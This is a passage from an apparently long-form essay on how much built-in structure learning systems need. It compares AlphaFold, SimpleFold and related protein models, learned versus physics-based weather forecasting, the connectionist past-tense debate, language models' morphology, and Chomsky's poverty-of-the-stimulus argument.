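where *z*ᵢⱼ is the entry for residues *i* and *j*, *W*ₐ and *W*ᵦ are learned weights, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and the sum runs over every third residue *k*. The other kind, triangle attention, also computes how much each third residue should count. Neither contains the rule about distances. They only bring together the information that a network would need to learn it. This is expensive, since a protein of 1,000 residues has a million entries and a thousand triangles for each.

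Finally, a structure module turns the table into atomic positions. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, and is equivariant to rotations and shifts of the whole protein. During training, carefully tuned penalties discourage chemically impossible structures.

AlphaFold 2 nevertheless contained less engineering than its predecessor in some respects. The first AlphaFold received hand-chosen summary statistics of the alignment and predicted distances that often contradicted each other, so a physics-based program had to reconcile them. AlphaFold 2 takes the alignment itself as input and learns the whole mapping from it to the structure. Its designers used their knowledge of proteins mostly to decide which pieces of information the network could combine, and they did not write rules for how particular sequences fold.

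### What AlphaFold 3 removed

DeepMind removed several of these components in AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, explain that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had reduced its accuracy only slightly. Rigid bodies designed for amino acids were also awkward to use for other molecules.

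AlphaFold 3 replaces the structure module with a network trained to predict true atomic coordinates from ones with random noise added. To predict a new structure, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. AlphaFold 3 has no rigid bodies, equivariance or chemical penalties. Training on randomly rotated and shifted structures takes the place of equivariance. Examples with little noise teach the network local chemistry, which made the penalties unnecessary, and examples with a lot of noise teach it the overall shape.

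AlphaFold 3's designers also reduced the part that processes the alignment from 48 blocks of layers to four. But they kept the 48 blocks that process the table of pairs almost unchanged, including the triangle updates. AlphaFold 3 is more accurate on proteins than the version it replaced, but both are less accurate on proteins with few known relatives.

Because of its freer design, AlphaFold 3 tended to invent plausible compact structures for stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape. An earlier version, AlphaFold-Multimer, usually drew such stretches as long loose loops, so Abramson and colleagues added its predictions to the training data. AlphaFold 3 learned from these examples and invented compact structures much less often.

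### SimpleFold

In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (September 2025, revised December 2025) removed nearly all the remaining built-in structure. Their model consists of standard transformer layers, without alignments, a table of pairs, triangle updates or equivariance. They trained versions with 100 million to 3 billion weights.

SimpleFold learns by flow matching, a close relative of AlphaFold 3's noise removal. The training program takes the true coordinates *x* of a protein's atoms and a set of random coordinates *ε*, and mixes them:

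*xₜ* = *t* *x* + (1 − *t*) *ε*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the real structure. The network receives the mixture, *t* and the sequence, and is trained to predict the velocity *x* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the structure. Suppose one coordinate of an atom is 10 and the noise value for it is 2. At *t* = 0.25 the mixture is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, and the correct velocity is 8. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 adds 6, which gives 10. For a new protein, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities in several hundred small steps. Different starting noise can produce different shapes, which is useful because many proteins have more than one.

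The model learns to handle rotations by training on randomly rotated structures, as AlphaFold 3 does, but its design still includes some knowledge of proteins. Most of its layers work on one token per residue, made by averaging that residue's atoms. In the first and last layers, atoms exchange information only with atoms of nearby residues in the chain. A rule-based chemistry program supplies typical atom positions within each amino acid. Wang and colleagues added a second training objective, which compares the predicted distances between neighbouring atoms with the true ones. When they switched it off in the last phase of training a mid-sized model, the overall shapes were as good as with it on, but a score for local accuracy fell from 0.767 to 0.711.

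They tested SimpleFold on 183 recent proteins (CAMEO22) and on 70 harder ones from the 2020 contest (CASP14). They compared it with AlphaFold 2 and with Meta's ESMFold, which does without alignments but keeps a table of pairs and triangle updates. TM-score and GDT-TS measure the overall shape and LDDT measures local distances, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were:

| Test | Model | TM-score | GDT-TS | LDDT |
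|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO22 | AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.844 | 0.816 |
| CAMEO22 | ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| CAMEO22 | SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.837 | 0.802 | 0.773 |
| CAMEO22 | SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.803 | 0.746 | 0.721 |
| CASP14 | AlphaFold 2 | 0.845 | 0.783 | 0.778 |
| CASP14 | ESMFold | 0.701 | 0.622 | 0.637 |
| CASP14 | SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.720 | 0.639 | 0.666 |
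| CASP14 | SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.611 | 0.513 | 0.537 |

The largest SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's TM-score on the easier test but only 85% on the harder one. It is slightly behind ESMFold on the easier test and slightly ahead on the harder one, although their median TM-scores on the harder test are equal.

AlphaFold 2's large lead on CASP14 probably comes more from its alignments than from its triangle updates, since ESMFold also has triangle updates and did no better than SimpleFold. Results on proteins without known relatives, where an alignment can't help, support this. SimpleFold and AlphaFold 2 had average TM-scores of 0.433 and 0.430 on 77 such proteins, and 0.852 and 0.831 on 62 human-designed proteins.

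Wang and colleagues also stress efficiency. For a protein of 256 residues, one pass through the largest SimpleFold takes about 1.4 trillion operations, against 31 trillion for AlphaFold 2. But SimpleFold needs hundreds of passes. With the 500 steps used for the scores above, the largest version took 111 seconds on a protein of 1,024 residues, the same as AlphaFold 2, and it was slower than AlphaFold 2 on shorter proteins. With 200 steps it took 45 seconds, and a mid-sized version lost almost no accuracy with the fewer steps. BLOPIG's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* describes SimpleFold as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. This is true of the small versions, but it is true of the largest only for long proteins and fewer steps.

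### Where SimpleFold's knowledge came from

Only about 160,000 of the roughly 9 million structures used to train the largest SimpleFold came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the other 98%. SimpleFold resembles the chess transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations. A plain network can imitate an engineered system even if it could not match that system by training only on the original data.

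Wang and colleagues tested this objection. They trained a version with 700 million weights on experimental structures alone, used it to predict structures for more proteins, trained a new model on those predictions, and then repeated the process. The average TM-scores were:

| Training data | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures only | 0.785 | 0.606 |
| Plus its own predictions, second round | 0.805 | 0.649 |
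| Plus predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold | 0.829 | 0.680 |

The model improved by learning from itself and made up about half of the difference. As Wang and colleagues conclude, the plain design therefore does not depend entirely on its engineered teachers, although the teachers do improve it. The experiment still relied on the teachers indirectly, because the researchers reused their earlier list of proteins, which included only those that the earlier systems had predicted with confidence.

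SimpleFold has a second source of knowledge, the protein language model ESM2, which turns each sequence into lists of numbers that SimpleFold takes as input. ESM2 is a transformer with 3 billion weights, trained to predict hidden amino acids in a large collection of natural sequences. It seems to have learned much of what an alignment contains from this training. SimpleFold and ESMFold both rely on ESM2 and fail on some of the same proteins, and Wang and colleagues attribute these shared failures to ESM2.

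The predicted structures carry over some of what AlphaFold 2's designers built in. ESM2 learned from sequences without seeing any structures, so it carries over no engineered account of folding, and relying on it is consistent with Sutton's advice. But through ESM2, SimpleFold draws on far more data than its 9 million structures, and evolution produced much of that data.

### Training without a component

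A fairer test of AlphaFold's components is to train models with and without them on the same data. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues did this with Boltz-1, an open-source descendant of AlphaFold 3, at three sizes. One version had the full design. Another, Pairmixer, kept triangle multiplication but dropped triangle attention and the updates to individual residues. The third used a plain transformer in its main part, which updated only the individual residues, not the table of pairs. All three versions still had an alignment module.

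Pairmixer was at least as accurate as the full design at every size, and its large version needed only 66% of the training time. The plain transformer did worse than Pairmixer at every size, even when its small and medium versions trained for as long as the full design. The model therefore needed to update the table of pairs but did not need triangle attention. *MiniFold* (2025) similarly showed that the table-processing layers in models like ESMFold could be drastically simplified with little or no loss of accuracy.

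This result is compatible with SimpleFold, which has no table, if a plain transformer can make up for the missing table with more data. SimpleFold had ESM2 and millions of predicted structures. It also folds only single proteins, whereas Boltz-1 has to place drugs and DNA as well. Nobody seems to have settled the question by training SimpleFold with and without a table on the same 9 million structures. *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity in Fully Atomistic De Novo Protein Design* (2025) provides a partial test from protein design. It reports that adding just three triangle updates to a transformer-based model improved every measure, although the updates remained optional because they use so much memory.

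### Removing a component from a trained model

In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) instead took components out of a finished model, OpenFold, which is an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2. They skipped one kind of component at a time in all 48 blocks and measured how far the TM-score fell on 154 proteins that the intact model predicted well.

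Skipping triangle attention made little difference for most proteins, which agrees with the Pairmixer result. Skipping triangle multiplication ruined some predictions and barely affected others, and skipping both left accuracy poor. When the model kept only one of its attention operations, the one that works on the alignment, accuracy fell by a median of just 0.089. Skipping the transition layers did the most damage, lowering accuracy by a median of 0.765 for the layers that process the table and 0.829 for those that process the alignment. These are ordinary fully connected layers, which are found in every transformer and were not designed for proteins.

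That last result shows why a designer can't decide what to build from such experiments. The remaining parts of the model were trained to work with the part that was removed. In the earlier example, a network has to turn an input of 2 into 6. If it multiplies the input by each of two weights and adds the results, training might settle on weights of 2 and 1. Deleting the second weight reduces the output to 4, so the weight looks indispensable, yet a network trained with only one weight would learn 3 and output 6. Conversely, a part that a finished model can do without may have helped it learn, as tree search did for MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man.

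Removal experiments are better suited to finding out how a particular model works. In *Match and Correct* (November 2026), Khire, Manikandan and colleagues estimated the distances between residues from OpenFold's table after each of its 48 blocks, which they call layers. After only 9 blocks, the distances implied roughly the right fold. Impossible triangles became more common, then rarer, then more common and rarer again. They should have become rarer with each block if triangle updates steadily made the distances more consistent.

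Khire and colleagues also skipped the triangle updates in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on. Accuracy dropped suddenly once they had reached about layer 30, near the start of the second decline in impossible triangles. OpenFold clearly needs the updates, and the position of the drop fits DeepMind's reason for adding them, which was to correct the geometry. But when the researchers shuffled the errors in the estimated distances among pairs of similar length, the number of impossible triangles rose and fell in a similar way, so they could not say whether the updates were correcting the geometry.

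### Larger models and predicted data

Developers of the most accurate models have mostly kept the table of pairs and made it bigger. *SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, compared several ways to enlarge an AlphaFold 3-style model. Lengthening the list of numbers for each pair from 128 to 256 helped much more than doubling the number of layers, and going to 512 helped a little more. The resulting model beat AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks in the FoldBench benchmark. One version uses a form of triangle attention whose computation grows with the square of a protein's length instead of the cube.

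SeedFold's developers trained it on 26.5 million structures, 147 times as many as they had from experiments. Nearly all the others were AlphaFold 2 predictions. They argue that AlphaFold 3 lost the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2 and may therefore generalise badly from too little data, so they used the older, more constrained model to generate more. Facebook's researchers had used a convolutional network to help train a vision transformer for much the same reason. Both methods require that somebody has already built the more constrained system.

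Later models continue in this direction. *biological molecules as language* describes ESMFold2 as a refinement of AlphaFold 3's design that can use a language model instead of alignments. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026), from November, still uses AlphaFold's table of pairs with both kinds of triangle update. SimpleFold showed that a plain transformer can predict most protein structures well, but it has not yet given developers a reason to abandon the table.

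### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters also have learned models that depend on an engineered system. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long used a physics model, the IFS, which uses the laws of physics to compute how the atmosphere will change. On 25 February 2025 it began running a learned model, the AIFS, alongside the IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS beats physics models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, by up to 20%, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The AIFS contains no equations of motion, but its designers have added a little physics. An earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, added a final layer that replaces negative amounts with zero. Rain forecasts improved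 substantially, partly because the model predicted less false drizzle.

ECMWF trained the AIFS on the years 1979 to 2022 of ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather known as a reanalysis. Measurements leave gaps over oceans and at high altitudes, which ECMWF fills by combining the measurements with short forecasts from a 2016 version of the IFS. Every new AIFS forecast also starts from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes using the IFS and about 60 million observations. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports what happened when ECMWF upgraded the IFS. The physics forecasts improved, but five learned models that started from the new estimates did no better or got worse. The models that got worse, including the AIFS, were those that had received extra training on the IFS's recent output. ECMWF trained the next AIFS partly on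 output from the upgraded system. ERA5 is closer to measurement than the predicted structures used to train SimpleFold, since observations constantly correct it, but a model trained on either learns partly from the output of an engineered model.

The learned model still does worse than the physics-based one on some forecasts. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two systems' forecasts of wind near the ground at more than 9,000 weather stations from July to November 2025, using the versions that produce 50 slightly different forecasts to show the uncertainty. The raw IFS forecasts were substantially better at every range up to 15 days. After a statistical correction based on past errors, the gap was much smaller and mostly significant only for the first few days. One likely reason for the gap is that the AIFS works on a grid of about 30 km and the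 IFS on one of 9 km, so the AIFS misses more of the local terrain. A correction for each place can partly make up for this.

Some researchers have tried to forecast the weather by learning from observations alone, without a physics model. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang et al., 2026) reports that earlier attempts performed much worse than operational physics models and typically used grids of about 100 km. Its system, ObsCast, uses one network to turn satellite, radar and station data into a map of current weather on a grid of about 5 km. A second network learns to predict these maps from the previous six hours of observations. Over the United States, ObsCast predicted temperature, wind and humidity near the ground more accurately than the main American short-range physics model for up to 18 hours. The one exception was temperature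 after 14 hours, where the physics model was slightly better when both were compared with station measurements. ObsCast's advantage for rain lasted only 4 to 8 hours. Its errors grew along the Canadian border because it lacks the continuous forecast of incoming weather that a regional physics model gets from a global one.

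## The English past tense: rules or associations

Chess and protein folding are mainly evidence about what machines need. In the 1980s, a small neural network that learned the past tense of English verbs became evidence in the other dispute, about how children come to know a language. Linguists had treated the past tense as a clear case of following rules. Regular verbs add "-ed", pronounced "t" in "walked", "d" in "jogged" and as an extra syllable in "melted". About 180 verbs are irregular, such as "go", which becomes "went".

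Children typically start with a few past tenses, mostly of common irregular verbs, and get them right. Later they also say "goed" or "wented", sometimes in the same conversation as "went", and these errors fade over several years. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that young children also add "-ed" to invented verbs, turning "rick" into "ricked". The children had never heard "ricked", so many researchers concluded that they had learned a rule.

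In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed that people could behave as if they followed a rule without having one in their heads. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

### The 1986 model

The network has 460 input units, which represent the sounds of a verb's stem, and 460 output units, which represent the sounds of its past tense. A single layer of 211,600 adjustable weights connects every input unit to every output unit. All the weights start at zero.

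The units cannot represent the order of sounds directly, because each is either on or off. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. With # for the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#. English has too many possible triples to give each its own unit, so they described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether the vocal cords vibrate. Each unit stands for three features, one from each sound in a triple. The unit for "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant" comes on for both k-a-m and p-a-t, so what the network learns about one word carries over to similar ones.

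An output unit adds up the weights from all active input units to get its net input, and comes on with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/*T*))

where θ is the unit's threshold and *T* controls how random the result is. If the unit is on when it should be off, the program subtracts 1 from each weight from an active input and adds 1 to the threshold. If the unit is off when it should be on, the program does the reverse, and if the unit is right, nothing changes.

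Suppose the input is "come" and the output unit stands for a feature of the "-ed" ending. In this invented example, three input units are active, with weights 3, 1 and −2, the threshold is 0 and *T* is 1. The net input is 2, so the unit comes on with probability 0.88, which favours "comed". The target is "came", so the program changes the weights to 2, 0 and −3 and the threshold to 1. The net input is now −1, which is 2 below the threshold, so the probability falls to 0.12. Regular verbs that sound like "come" use some of the same weights, so this correction also makes their "-ed" endings less likely, until the program makes errors on those verbs and raises the weights again. Rumelhart and McClelland set *T* to 200, so a single correction had much less effect than it does here.

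They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 verbs 190 times.

### The dip and the new verbs

During the first ten rounds, the network learned regular and irregular verbs equally well. When the other 410 verbs were added, it got worse at the common irregular ones. The researchers compared how strongly the output supported several candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". From about round 11 to round 30, the regularised forms together had more support than the correct one. Support for the correct form then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

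The network also matched children's speech in some finer details. Preschoolers regularise verbs like "blow" most and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least, and so did the network. Rumelhart and McClelland explained that "felt" and "caught" already end in a "t" sound, as many regular past tenses do. As training went on, forms like "wented" became more common relative to forms like "goed", as they do in children.

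Finally, they gave the network 86 verbs it had never seen and let it produce any string of sounds. For the 14 irregular ones it mostly produced regular forms such as "catched", but it also found "wept" and "clung". The results for the 72 regular verbs were:

| Forms with substantial support | Verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
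| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland left out the last row and counted 60 successes out of 66. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Steven Pinker and Alan Prince counted 24 failures out of 72. Both counts are arithmetically correct, but the stricter one seems fairer for a model that is supposed to have mastered the regular pattern.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Some of the network's errors were very odd, such as "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "squawked" for "squat", and it produced no answer for "jump" or "soak". Rumelhart and McClelland noted that people make mistakes too, since the children in Berko's study gave regular past tenses for her invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children, and that children grow into adults who always know the past tense of "soak". They blamed the network's lack of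 a variable that could stand for any stem. A rule that adds "-ed" to a stem works whatever the stem sounds like, whereas the network had learned only responses to particular sound features.

They also objected to the features. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". Both words break down into the same triples (#al, alb, lba, bal, al#), so the network would represent them identically. No English verbs in the training set had this problem, but it is a serious flaw in a theory of how people represent words. Homophones are a problem even in English. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so a network that receives only sounds cannot produce both "rang" and "wrung".

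Pinker and Prince's strongest objection concerned the dip in the network's accuracy on irregular verbs, which began exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland changed the training vocabulary from 20% regular verbs to 80%. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the change by arguing that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know in the present tense, and that children's vocabulary grows explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. The share of regular verbs in the children's vocabulary stayed close to 50% throughout, with no consistent rise before their errors began. Plurals are even harder to reconcile with the network's explanation, because they are mostly regular from the start. Yet one boy, Adam, said "feet" nine times, beginning at age two, before he first said "foots" at three.

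The psychologists Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever added in 1988 that the network had learned the pattern only because its designers had built linguistic structure into the features. Rumelhart and McClelland had been open about part of this, writing that they wanted features that gave "a natural basis for generalizations to emerge". One feature, for example, records whether a consonant is voiced, which determines whether the ending is pronounced "t", as in "walked", or "d", as in "jogged". The designers thus gave the network the categories linguists use to state the rule, but not the rule itself. In Marcus's terms, they built in a representational format (*r*) but no knowledge of the past tense (*k*). The criticism therefore counts against any claim that the network started as a blank slate, but not against the narrower claim that it learned the pattern without an explicit rule.

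### A rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones

Pinker and Prince's alternative, which Pinker later called "words and rules", has two mechanisms. People memorise irregular past tenses one by one, and produce regular ones with a rule that applies to any verb. A memorised form blocks the rule, so an adult who remembers "went" does not say "goed". Children sometimes say "goed" because their memory of "went" is still too weak to block the rule.

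The account explains several differences between the two kinds of verb. Irregular verbs tend to be common or to resemble each other, like "sing" and "ring", and both properties make them easier to remember. "Forwent" sounds strange even to people who use "forgo", because they have rarely heard it, while the past tenses of rare regular verbs sound no stranger than the verbs themselves. Verbs made from nouns are regular even when they sound like irregular ones. For example, people in the 1920s began to say "joy-rided", although they said "rode".

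The rule account is less successful at explaining when the errors begin. Pinker and Prince suggested that the rule mechanism might mature late or, more likely in their view, that children first have to work out which past tense belongs to which verb. They also showed that rules can produce a dip in accuracy much as the network does, so the dip could not be used to decide between rules and associations. Suppose a learner forms tentative rules that compete, and each rule's score is how closely it matches the verb multiplied by the number of examples supporting it. For "speak", a rule based on "spoke" alone matches closely and scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The regular rule matches loosely, and after two examples it scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. After four examples it scores 0.8, and the learner says "speaked".

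McClelland and Patterson later looked for predictions that could distinguish the rule account from the network account. If children acquire a rule, they should start using it suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means. A network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both sound and meaning. In McClelland and Patterson's reading of the evidence, children and adults behave like the network on all these points.

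### Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general case against connectionism, the approach of modelling the mind with neural networks, in the same volume of *Cognition* as Pinker and Prince. They observed that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built from symbols, because both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. A neural network doesn't guarantee this, since one could train it to represent one thought and not the other. A network might be arranged so that it always handles both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that it would then merely implement a symbol system.

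They also complained that connectionism treats learning as "a sort of statistical modeling", when some learning consists of forming and testing hypotheses. Their argument about systematicity concerns what an architecture guarantees, so networks that behave systematically do not refute it. But such networks make the guarantee less important, because a network may become systematic through training.

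### Later networks and invented words

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, although language researchers had by then adopted the model's emphasis on statistics. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) returned to the question with a better design, the encoder-decoder, in which one network reads the verb's sounds in order and another writes the past tense one sound at a time. The encoder-decoder needs no triples, so it can tell "albal" from "albalbal". They concluded that it answered most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task.

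A network can get real verbs right and still generalise differently from people, so the harder test uses invented verbs. Maria Corkery and colleagues (2019) retrained Kirov and Cotterell's network several times from different random starting weights. Its agreement with people's judgements of invented verbs varied from run to run, and even the runs' combined results fitted those judgements less well than an older rule-based program did.

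Kate McCurdy and colleagues (2020) studied German plurals, where no ending has a majority. Marcus and others had argued in 1995 that networks would extend the most frequent pattern rather than the regular one. They argued that the two differ in German, because speakers readily add the rare ending "-s" to unusual words. McCurdy and colleagues compared the plurals that German speakers and a network produced for invented nouns. The speakers varied a lot and used two of the endings more often for unusual-sounding nouns. The network favoured the most frequent ending, did not vary as the speakers did, and did not show their shift for unusual-sounding nouns. These results largely support Marcus's prediction.

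Transformers have not closed the gap. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney trained five small transformers on Spanish verbs. In some irregular verbs, the "I" form of the present (*pongo*, "I put") shares its stem with all the subjunctive forms (*ponga*, *pongas*), while the other ordinary present forms have a different stem (*pones*). In three of the transformers, the labels for person, number and mood had no position in the input sequence, so their order could not matter. When only 10% of the training verbs were irregular, these three got 68 to 70% of all forms right, while the other two got 59% and 53%. When 90% were irregular, all five got 81 to 83% right. As with the symmetries in image recognition, building in the assumption that label order is irrelevant helped most when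 relevant examples were scarce.

The researchers then tested the transformers on 15 invented verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. The speakers produced the expected stem more often in the "I" form (37%) than in the subjunctive (27 to 29%). When 10% of the training verbs were irregular, the three transformers with unordered labels showed the opposite pattern, producing it 0 to 4% of the time in the "I" form and 79 to 88% in the subjunctive. The other two transformers scored about the same on both forms. However, the invented verbs alternated between consonants in ways that Spanish verbs do not, so part of the failure may come from unfamiliar sounds rather than the pattern of forms.

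### Rule or analogy in large language models

Rules and analogies often give the same answer, so a large language model's ability to inflect new words does not show how it does so. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for cases where the two differ. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary.

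The researchers chose GPT-J, an open model whose training text is public, and fitted two simple programs to the relevant words in that text. The first derives rules and applies the most reliable one that matches. The second, an analogy program, stores every example and picks the ending whose examples are most similar to the new word. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule program chose "-ity", the usual ending after "-tive". GPT-J chose "-ness", and so did the analogy program when it counted every occurrence of a word, because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the text and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

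On the 50 invented adjectives in each class, the two programs matched GPT-J equally well for "-able" and "-ish". For "-ous", the analogy program agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time and the best version of the rule program 66%. For "-ive", the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-J was also more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even in the most regular classes. Hofmann and colleagues argue that GPT-J therefore cannot be using rules, because a rule would not need to store its outputs. But a system could apply a rule to new words and also remember words it has seen often. The evidence from invented words therefore matters more, and it favours analogy only modestly.

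They also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the two endings. The table shows how often each system agreed with the speakers' majority choice:

| System | "-ive" | "-ous" |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy program, each word counted once | 76% | 64% |
| Rule program, each word counted once | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-J | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

Guessing would give 50%. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the language models did poorly because they rely on how often each word occurs, whereas people seem to count how many different words follow a pattern. The larger model did worse, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

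*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) also suggests that training data matters. It compared language models with native speakers on the plurals of 30 invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is, probably because larger communities write more text.

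### Rothschild's modest associationism

Associationists hold that people and animals learn by gradually strengthening and weakening links in response to experience, as Rumelhart and McClelland's network did. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) leaves open whether today's deep learning systems are good models of human learning, but asks what we could learn from them about human learning if they were.

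Rothschild argues that supervised learning, in which a system compares its output with a target and corrects itself, is at the core of many systems that seem to work differently. For a language model, the target is the next word of the text. To train an image generator, programmers add known noise to pictures and the network learns to predict the noise. A game-playing program can learn to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as targets. He considers the discovery of these reformulations as important as faster hardware and more data.

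This supports the associationist ideas that one learning mechanism works in many domains and that it works by making small corrections of error. Gradient descent closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, in which an animal adjusts its associations in proportion to the error of its overall prediction. Rothschild also thinks deep learning has nearly demolished the old objection that associative learning is too weak to produce structured thought. That is true of what such learning can achieve in principle, but not of what it can achieve with the amount of language a child hears.

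Rothschild also answers Sutton's remark that supervised learning does not happen in nature. He agrees that animals do not receive labelled examples, but suggests that brains may construct their own targets. An animal that predicts what it will see next soon finds out whether it was right, and dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between expected and actual reward.

He sets three limits to this associationism. First, it describes how a system is trained, not what the trained system does, and a language model that works through a problem step by step looks more like a reasoner than a conditioned animal. Second, deep learning also depends on architectures, such as convolution and attention, that go well beyond what the associationists proposed. Third, associationism does not imply empiricism, because a general learning mechanism can work on innately structured inputs or alongside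 innate biases about number, agents or space. The 1986 network already combined general learning with structured inputs, since its learning rule was not specific to language but its 460 input units could represent only the sounds of words.

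## Syntax: language models and the argument for innate grammar

Chomsky's case for innate knowledge of language rests mainly on syntax, the way words combine into sentences, and less on the forms of single words, such as past tenses. His poverty of the stimulus argument is that children hear too little evidence for the grammar they end up with.

### The argument and its standard example

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out roughly as follows:

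1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. The sentences a child hears are too few and too ambiguous to exclude most of the wrong rules.
3. Children nevertheless reliably arrive at the correct rule.
4. A learner without biases specific to language could not reliably do so from the same sentences.
5. Children therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to the correct rule.

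The first three premises show only that children have some inductive bias, which is true of every learner. The bias has to be specific to language only if the fourth premise is true, so most of the dispute is about that premise and about how little evidence children get.

The standard example is the forming of yes/no questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and a child who hears many such pairs could adopt either of two rules:

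- Word order: move the first auxiliary (a verb such as "is", "can" or "has") to the front.
- Structure: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

Both rules give the right question here, and for nearly every sentence a small child hears. They differ when another auxiliary comes before the main one, as in "The man who is tall is happy." The word-order rule produces "Is the man who tall is happy?" and the structural rule produces "Is the man who is tall happy?" To apply the structural rule, a speaker has to treat the subject, here "the man who is tall," as a single unit, however long it is. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children under about four and a half got 38% of such questions right, and older children, up to almost six, got 80% right.

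King recounts two conflicting estimates of how often children hear a sentence that would settle the matter. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz searched back issues of the *Wall Street Journal* and estimated that a child hears about 7,500 examples in the first three years, or seven a day. Geoffrey Sampson searched a British corpus that includes conversations between parents and children, and estimated one every ten days. Sampson's estimate seems the better guide, since few parents talk the way newspapers are written.

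However, indirect evidence might be enough. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen showed in 2005 that a program that only counts short word sequences can pick out the correct question, because "who is" is common and "who tall" is rare. Other researchers found in 2008 that this method fails on other types of sentence. In 2011, Chomsky and three co-authors responded to such work by arguing that question formation had only ever been an illustration, and that deeper properties of syntax are harder to learn.

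Another example concerns "wanna". English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" to "Who do you wanna kiss?", but cannot shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" the same way. Nobody explains this to children, yet by about age four they judge such sentences much as adults do.

### Gold's theorem

Nativists often support the argument with a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. A learner hears sentences of one language, in any order and with repetitions, and each sentence appears at least once. Nobody tells the learner which strings of words are not sentences. The learner guesses a grammar after each sentence, and succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct grammar and never changes it. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages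 and at least one infinite one.

A vocabulary of one word, "ha", is enough to show why. In the infinite language, "ha" can be repeated any number of times, while each finite language sets a maximum. Suppose a learner can learn all the finite languages. An opponent says "ha" over and over until the learner guesses the language that contains only "ha", which it must do eventually, since that might be the right answer. The opponent then adds "ha ha" and keeps repeating the two sentences until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two, and so on. In the long run the opponent presents every sentence of the infinite language, but the learner never settles on it. A learner that guesses the infinite language early can stay wrong forever, because if the language is finite, no sentence will contradict the guess.

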